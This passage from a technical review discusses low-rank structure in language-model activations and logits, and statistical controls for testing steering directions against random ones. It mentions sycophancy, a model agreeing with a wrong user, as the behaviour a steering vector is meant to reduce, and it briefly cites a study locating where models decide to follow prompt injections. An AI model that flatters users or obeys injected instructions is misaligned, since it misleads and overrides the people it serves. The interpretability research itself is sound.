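Tang and colleagues also tried to switch a prompt from one relation to another. When they injected the new relation's activation within the learned subspace, 58.8% of answers followed the new relation, compared with 2.5% without intervention. A subspace of the same size taken from an unrelated task gave 3.3%, and a random one, which contains less than 2% of the activation difference's energy on average, gave 2.3%.

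These results are good evidence that a small, specific part of the activation difference can change the answer. They don't show that the difference itself is low-rank, because most of its energy could lie outside the subspace.

### What the patched directions carry

It is less clear that the subspace represents the task. Tang and colleagues built it from the unembedding vectors of the correct answers, at a layer close to the output. By that layer, the clean run may already have computed the answer, "Lima", so patching could transfer that answer without the rule "give the capital".

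Several of their other findings fit both explanations. Within the subspace, activations for the same relation cluster whatever the prompt's format, but answers to the same relation are also similar to one another (for example, all capitals or all languages). When irrelevant examples replaced relevant ones, accuracy fell along with the alignment between the activation and the correct answer's unembedding vector (a correlation of 0.787), as we would expect if the subspace carries the answer.

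Patching between different queries would distinguish the two explanations. We could take the subspace component from a clean run that asks about Peru and insert it into a corrupted run that asks about Kenya. The model would answer "Nairobi" if the subspace carries the rule and "Lima" if the subspace carries the answer itself.

The dimensions outside the subspace also have more effect than the 0% recovery suggests. In a follow-up experiment, Tang and colleagues split the change that the examples cause into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then added each part separately while running the model without examples. With 12 examples, the inside part gave about 66% accuracy, the outside part 58%, and the full prompt 75%. If the accuracy without examples was about 40%, the outside part restored around half of the gain. They conclude that the subspace is the main carrier of the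 task but not the only one.

Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Makelov and others on a more general problem with patching subspaces. Such patches can produce an interpretability illusion, in which they change behaviour although the model doesn't normally use the patched subspace. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate is +1 in clean runs and −1 in corrupted runs, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate determines the output but is 0 in every normal run.

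| Patch into the corrupted run (−1, 0) | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Component along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The clean and corrupted runs give the same output, and so does patching the whole activation. But patching along (1, 1) changes the output, because that direction combines a coordinate that differs between the runs with one that affects the output. A researcher who tried only that direction would wrongly conclude that the model uses it to store the concept.

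In Tang and colleagues' experiments, patching the whole activation always worked better than patching the subspace, so the clean activation contains something that changes the answer. This makes a pure illusion of the kind in the table unlikely, but part of the subspace's effect could still be such an illusion. In Qwen, patching the whole activation raised accuracy from 32.5% to 57.0%, but patching only the dimensions outside the subspace lowered it to 21.0%, so mixing parts of two activations can evidently produce a state that works worse than either.

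To measure the activation changes themselves, Tang and colleagues drew 50 different sets of examples for eight relations and subtracted the activation without examples from the activation with 1, 2, 4 or 10 of them. In the two relations they plot, the changes within the subspace became more alike as the number of examples grew, mostly between one and four. The shift therefore depends less on the particular examples when the prompt contains several from the same relation than when it contains only one.

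### Low rank in the outputs

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, look for shared dimensions in a model's predictions rather than its activations. They build a matrix with a row for each history (an opening piece of text) and a column for each pairing of a future (a piece of text that could follow) with a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For example, the entry in the row for "The capital of France" and the column for the future "is" and the token "Paris" would be high.

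If the only future were the empty text, the matrix would have to be low-rank, with rank at most d, because the model computes all its logits from one final activation of length d. With many futures, this limit no longer applies, because the model processes each combination of history and future separately.

Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia articles. For each future they kept the 50 most likely next tokens, so the matrix had roughly 500,000 columns. Its singular values followed a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was 0.536 for the trained OLMo-7b and 0.374 for an untrained OLMo-1b.

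They emphasise that α = 1/2 is a turning point. Above it, a fixed number of components is enough for any given accuracy, however large the matrix becomes, while below it the number has to grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. But an exponent just above 1/2 still means a very slow decline. The table gives our estimates of explained variance for 10,000 rows, assuming that the power laws hold for every component.

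| Matrix | First 100 components | First 1,000 components | 95% rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b, trained | 62% | 82% | about 5,000 |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | 25% | 52% | about 8,300 |
| Isotropic noise | 1.3% | 12% | about 9,350 |

The real 95% ranks are probably lower, because the fitted law leaves out the largest singular value and the smallest values fall off faster than it predicts. Still, this is a different kind of low rank from a change in which one component holds 80% of the energy. If the law continued for an unlimited number of histories, reaching 95% would take more than 10¹⁷ components, so the fixed limit has little practical meaning at that threshold.

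Golowich and colleagues also measured the error in the model's predictions. They kept the leading components, converted the approximate logits back to probabilities, and computed the average KL divergence from the model's real probabilities. The error fell as a power law as the rank increased from 5 to 500, and the curve was similar for smaller parts of the matrix. As OLMo-1b trained, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply at first and then rose slowly.

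Their generation test checks whether the responses to one prompt can be assembled from the responses to others. It used OLMo-1b, 40,000 histories and 10,000 futures. For each target prompt, they used regression to express its row of the matrix as a weighted sum of the other rows. To generate text, they ran the model on each of the other histories followed by the text generated so far, summed the logits using these weights, and sampled the next token from the result. The model never received the target prompt during generation, although the regression needed that prompt's logits.

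For a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, this method produced a plausible continuation about the station's owner. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the words among the histories and among the futures, turning both into nonsense, the method still picked up information from the prompt. In both versions, its output over 15 tokens was closer to the real model's than the output of three baselines: weights fitted only to the next token, a model that could see only the last five tokens, and an earlier training checkpoint. The fit isn't trivial, because the regression had to match about 500,000 values with 40,000 weights. But the method sums 40,000 rows, so its success doesn't show that a few dimensions are enough.

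These results apply directly to prompts, because the histories can be prompts and the futures can be questions. Subtracting the no-prompt row from every other row gives the changes that the prompts cause in the logits and alters the rank by at most one. The slow power law therefore suggests that different prompts share many of their effects on the output but also have a long tail of smaller, more specific effects.

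The rank of the outputs doesn't determine the rank of the hidden activations. Suppose ten histories set the activation to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 along a single direction, and the j-th future is the question "Is the number j?" If the logit for "yes" is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 otherwise, the output matrix is the 10-by-10 identity matrix, which has rank ten even though the activations have rank one. The activations can also have a higher rank than the outputs, since they can vary along many directions that never affect a prediction.

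Golowich and colleagues also prove that, for texts of a given length, the logit matrices have rank at most d exactly when a recurrent model with d hidden numbers could produce the same predictions. In that model, each new token multiplies the hidden numbers by a matrix chosen for that token and position. When the rank is low, a small linear state is therefore enough to reproduce the outputs, but a transformer with the same outputs may compute them in a completely different way. The logit matrices were also approximately low-rank in Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. This supports treating low rank as a property of the predictions rather than of the transformer's residual stream.

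## Testing a few dimensions against random ones by intervention

A spectrum doesn't measure how later layers respond, so researchers have to intervene to test whether a few dimensions matter, as Tang and colleagues did with their subspace. Let h be an activation, h′ the activation at the same place in another run, v a unit-length direction, and V a matrix whose columns are a few perpendicular unit-length directions.

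| Intervention | New activation | What a change in behaviour suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + cv | The direction is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Removing | h − VVᵀh | The behaviour depends on these directions |
| Replacing | h + VVᵀ(h′ − h) | The difference between the runs acts through these directions |

Any large enough change to an activation can alter the output, so researchers have to compare the effect of the tested direction with that of random directions. The result of this comparison depends on how strong the random interventions are and how closely their directions resemble the tested one.

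### Matching interventions by their effect on neutral text

*SteerCheck* tests a steering direction in Qwen3-14B meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The direction is the average difference between the last-token activations of paired texts at layer 28. Adding it to the tokens after the prompt shifted the logits in a forced choice between two answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 items.

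A common control adds random vectors of the same length. However, two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disturb the model. If F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to small changes in the activation, adding cv causes a KL divergence of about

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv.

Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for the real direction and 0.002 for a random one. At c = 1, the divergences are 0.1 and 0.001, so the real direction could outperform the random one merely because it has a stronger overall effect. The random vector must be ten times as long to cause the same divergence.

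*SteerCheck* therefore chooses c separately for each direction, so that the divergence on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens, is between 0.09 and 0.11. To see what this leaves free to vary, let g be the gradient of the behaviour score. The score changes by about c vᵀg, and substituting the value of c that gives the divergence κ yields

√(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, the comparison is between directions' effects on the behaviour relative to their effects on predictions in general.

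With this kind of matching, directions that have little effect on neutral text need long vectors, for which the linear approximation may fail. If effects were proportional to the added vector, v and −v would have opposite effects, and the average effect over isotropic directions would be close to zero. The average was 1.12, about a quarter of the real direction's effect, so general disruption apparently pushes the model towards the less sycophantic answer.

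### Three families of random directions

The study compares the real direction with 320 directions from each of three families. The first family is isotropic. The second consists of random combinations of the top eight principal components of the activations. The third is built from the same texts and in the same way as the real direction, except that the sign of each paired difference is flipped at random before averaging. This is meant to remove the consistent contrast between the two members of a pair.

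| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that exceed the real one | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosines with the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 |

The p-value threshold, fixed in advance, was 0.01. The real direction therefore beat the first two families on mean effect but narrowly failed to beat the third. Four of the 320 directions in the third family had a stronger effect, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.0156. If only two had been stronger, the p-value would have been 3/321, or 0.0093, and the real direction would have passed.

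The complete test also requires the real direction to beat every family on the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, which is roughly the fifth percentile. This effect was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven items the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The real direction didn't beat any of the three families, with adjusted p-values of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79. The correction for multiple comparisons leaves the largest p-value unchanged, so about 97% of the isotropic directions did at least as well on this measure. *SteerCheck* didn't establish how likely this part of the test is to detect a real effect, and it treats the complete result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the direction has no effect. Reversing the direction made the mean effect negative, at −3.90.

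The cosines explain much of the difference between the families. Isotropic directions are nearly perpendicular to the real one, while in eight dimensions a random direction's cosine with a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured value of 0.338 implies that about nine tenths of the real direction's squared length lies within the top eight components. The second family therefore compares the real direction with others in nearly the same small subspace. The real direction beat all 320 of them, so choosing a random direction within the subspace was not enough to reproduce its full effect.

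A quarter of the sign-flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real direction had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were very similar to the direction they were meant to test.

### Why flipped signs leave the direction in place

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the paired differences, u the unit vector along their mean, and ε₁, …, εₙ independent random signs. The sign-flipped vector is

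(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ.

Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢ(dᵢ·u). Because the signs are independent, the typical size of this component is the root mean square of dᵢ·u, divided by √n. The typical length of the whole vector is the root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖, also divided by √n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

This diagnostic measures how much of a typical difference's length lies along the mean. For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem.

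In the toy matrix from the first section, A is 0.95. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to the four rows, ten give a vector whose cosine with the mean is at least 0.95 in absolute value. Four give a vector perpendicular to the mean, and in the other two the rows cancel completely.

If all the differences were identical, A would be 1 and half of the sign patterns would reproduce the real direction exactly. With 100 pairs, the flipped average would typically be only a tenth as long as the real one. This shorter length would be the only evidence that the flipped differences point in opposite directions, and scaling the average to the required KL divergence would remove it.

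The square of A is the share of the uncentred energy that lies along the mean direction, so it can't be lower than the mean shift's own share. The more the differences share one direction, the more low-rank a prompt's effect looks, and the less a sign-flip control can separate. In the instruction-caused differences from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the mean shift held at least about half of the energy, so A is roughly 0.7 or more.

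*SteerCheck* computed A for 21 combinations of dataset and layer in two related series of Qwen models. The values ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 and correlated at 0.979 with the standard deviations from simulated sign flips. Resemblance limits which alternatives the comparison can exclude, but the paper stresses that it doesn't invalidate the p-value. The p-value's validity depends on whether the two members of each pair are interchangeable when there is no real contrast.

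After the main test, the study reconstructed all 960 random directions and grouped them by their cosine with the real one.

| Average cosine with the real direction | Effect, relative to the real direction |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has only 9% of its squared length along the real direction, but it produced 73% of the effect. KL matching may explain part of this. If the other 91% hardly affected predictions, matching the KL would require making the vector about 3.3 times as long, which would restore the full component along the real direction. If the other 91% affected neutral text as much as the real direction did but contributed nothing to the behaviour, the effect would be only 30%. The groups also mix the three families, so the table doesn't isolate the influence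 of the cosine. Still, the curve is so flat near the top that beating random directions can't show that the real direction is unique.

### Which directions passed and what they may represent

Failing the test means little if no direction can pass it, so *SteerCheck* tested directions for two other behaviours, continuing an English text in French and producing less toxic text. It used 512 items and 999 random directions per family.

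| Model | Behaviour | Mean effect | Effect in the lower tail | Complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Passed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic text | 2.65 | 0.61 | Passed |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic text | 1.12 | −0.29 | Failed |

These directions faced a different sign-flip control, which used exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. When the signs sum to zero, subtracting the mean difference d̄ from every pair changes nothing:

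Σ εᵢdᵢ = Σ εᵢ(dᵢ − d̄).

The control therefore acts on centred differences, so the shared shift cancels. In the toy matrix, the balanced patterns produce only perpendicular vectors or zero. This control is probably easier to beat than independent signs, so the three passes don't show whether the sycophancy direction would have passed under the same rules. None of the three remained a pass in a sensitivity check that allowed a small departure from interchangeable signs (Γ = 1.10).

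Other tests in the study suggest that the sycophancy direction may not represent sycophancy. The study used 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. It applied directions from Qwen and DeepSeek and scored each model's answers in two ways. All four combinations of model and scoring method showed better scores when the user was wrong, but three showed worse scores when the user was right. This would happen if the direction made the model oppose the user in general. The texts used to construct the Qwen direction could encourage this, since the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired answer with "Yes".

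*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the form of the answer. Steering directions had a standardised advantage of 4.94 over Gaussian vectors of equal length with the original answer encoding, but about zero when the encoding was reversed. A direction can therefore clearly beat random vectors even when much of its effect depends on how the answers are labelled.

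*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with three similar controls. The real directions had a mean effect of 0.124 over 109 steering settings, while random vectors matched in length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors matched in KL divergence all averaged close to zero. However, shuffled directions could average near zero even if half resembled the real direction and half resembled its opposite, because their effects would cancel. The upper end of the distribution of control effects is more informative, but 20 directions per control in each setting are too few to estimate it well.

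### Controls for removing and replacing activation

When an experiment removes part of a model's activations, the control must change them by the same amount. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) examined multiple-choice prompts in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The activations at one layer form a matrix H with one row per token. Eliasof computed the covariance between tokens, kept the leading 25% or 50% of its eigenvectors, and replaced H with PH, where P projects onto those eigenvectors. The dimensions in this experiment are patterns across tokens, not directions in activation space.

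As controls, Eliasof used random projections, random subsets of tokens, and Gaussian noise, each scaled so that the Frobenius norm of the change matched that of the real truncation for each prompt and layer. Eliasof measured the ratio of covariance between answer options to covariance within options at the final layer. Keeping 25% of the dimensions lowered this ratio by about 0.12 and accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. The table shows how much more the real truncation lowered the ratio than each control did, averaged over three layer positions.

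| Control of equal size | 25% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| Random subset of tokens | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.018 | 0.001 |

Gaussian noise of the same size did slightly more damage than the truncation at 25% and about the same at 50%, so a comparison with random projections alone would overstate how much the choice of dimensions matters. For accuracy, the truncation beat every control in only 2 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and rank. Eliasof concludes that the experiment identifies a region of layers involved in comparing answers, but not uniquely important directions.

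Besides discarding small components, the truncation removes the average activation of all the tokens, while a random projection keeps part of it. This happens because Eliasof centres H before computing the covariance, which makes the leading eigenvectors perpendicular to the vector of ones, but then multiplies the uncentred H by P. Some of the advantage over random projections may come from removing this average. Subtracting the mean, projecting the remainder and adding the mean back would test this.

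The choice of control also changes the conclusion in Eliasof's patching experiment, which copied the activations of a replacement answer into the original prompt. This increased the model's preference for the replacement answer by 3.67 log-probability units more than Gaussian noise of equal size did, but by only 0.49 more than an equally long patch in the surrounding context. Most of the apparent effect therefore didn't depend on patching the answer's own position.

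To test how much the direction of a replaced activation matters, researchers can also change it gradually. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with arithmetic problems in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied the activation of one reasoning token into the last prompt token of the second run. In the control, they replaced the copied activation h with

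‖h‖ (αĥ + √(1 − α²) û),

where ĥ is the unit vector along h and û is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The length stays the same, and α is the cosine with the original activation.

| Cosine α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Success depends strongly on direction, and it declines more steeply than in *SteerCheck*, where a cosine of 0.30 preserved most of the effect. One reason may be that steering adds a vector to an intact activation, whereas this patch replaces the whole activation. At α = 0.25, random content therefore makes up 94% of the patched activation's squared length.

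The success rate starts at 100% because Mehrafarin and colleagues tested only patches that had already succeeded, about 65,000 from 100 problems. They excluded failed patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. As a result, the control doesn't measure how often random vectors succeed overall, so we don't know the average advantage of real activations over random ones.

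The random successes also weaken the headline result that, for 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. The tested patches averaged 650 per problem, and at a success rate of 20.7%, that many random patches would succeed about 135 times for each. If these successes are spread fairly evenly across problems, random patches would also lead to the correct answer at least once for nearly every problem. They may succeed by disrupting the instruction to skip the reasoning, since the model answered only 8.7% of problems correctly under that instruction but 84.6% when it reasoned step by step.

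Size also matters for random subspaces, because small ones contain hardly any of an activation difference's energy, as in Tang and colleagues' control. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of prompt injection, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the energy, and a learned eight-dimensional subspace still changed the outcome 85.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for a random one.

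### Why different directions can have the same effect

Even a direction that beats every random control need not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the linear approximation in which steering with cv changes the logits by cJv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jw = 0 for some vector w, then

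J(v + w) = Jv,

so v and v + w have the same effect on the output. Any multiple of w works too, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. A strict version of the argument needs directions with exactly zero effect, but a small effect would make the vectors nearly equivalent in practice.

The argument is sound, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's evidence that most of activation space has no effect on the output is weak. They counted the sizeable singular values of the activation covariance over 200 prompts, found 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B, and treated the remaining directions as inert. But with 200 prompts, this method would classify at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions as inert whatever the model did. The covariance also only shows the directions in which activations vary, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify that these are the directions that affect the output.

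Their measurements suggest that random directions also affect the logits substantially. They added a random vector, perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length, and measured how far the logits moved. Across five traits, such as formality and politeness, this distance was 54% to 84% of the distance the steering vector moved them in Llama, and 85% to 105% in Qwen2.5-3B.

They emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to v moves the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length. The first change moved the logits 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as the second in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as far in Llama. But the first change has length ‖v‖ and the second about √2‖v‖, so we would expect a ratio of 0.71 if the logits were equally sensitive to all directions. This difference in length fully explains the Qwen result. The ratio is lower in Llama because replacing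 v also removes v's effect, which is larger than a random vector's.

The generated text nevertheless scored much the same on classifiers for each trait when Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of unit length. The average standardised difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This could happen without a large inert space, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the gradient of any one trait score, so it can change many logits while hardly affecting that trait. By comparison, the sycophancy direction in *SteerCheck* had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient of its behaviour score. A unit-length perturbation may also be small compared with the steering vector.

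Their most striking example, sentiment in Llama, has a simpler explanation. The average difference and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54 but nearly the same effect on the text. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the opposite direction would have been equally valid. If both directions had the same effect as the average difference, neither could be steering sentiment much. Reversing a strong direction reverses its effect, as the change from 4.23 to −3.90 in *SteerCheck* shows.

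If one direction controls a behaviour, a five-dimensional subspace that contains it and four inert directions will outperform random subspaces as clearly as that direction alone would. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many dimensions are needed. To find the smallest set that works, researchers have to remove directions from the subspace, separately and in combination, and check whether the effect remains.
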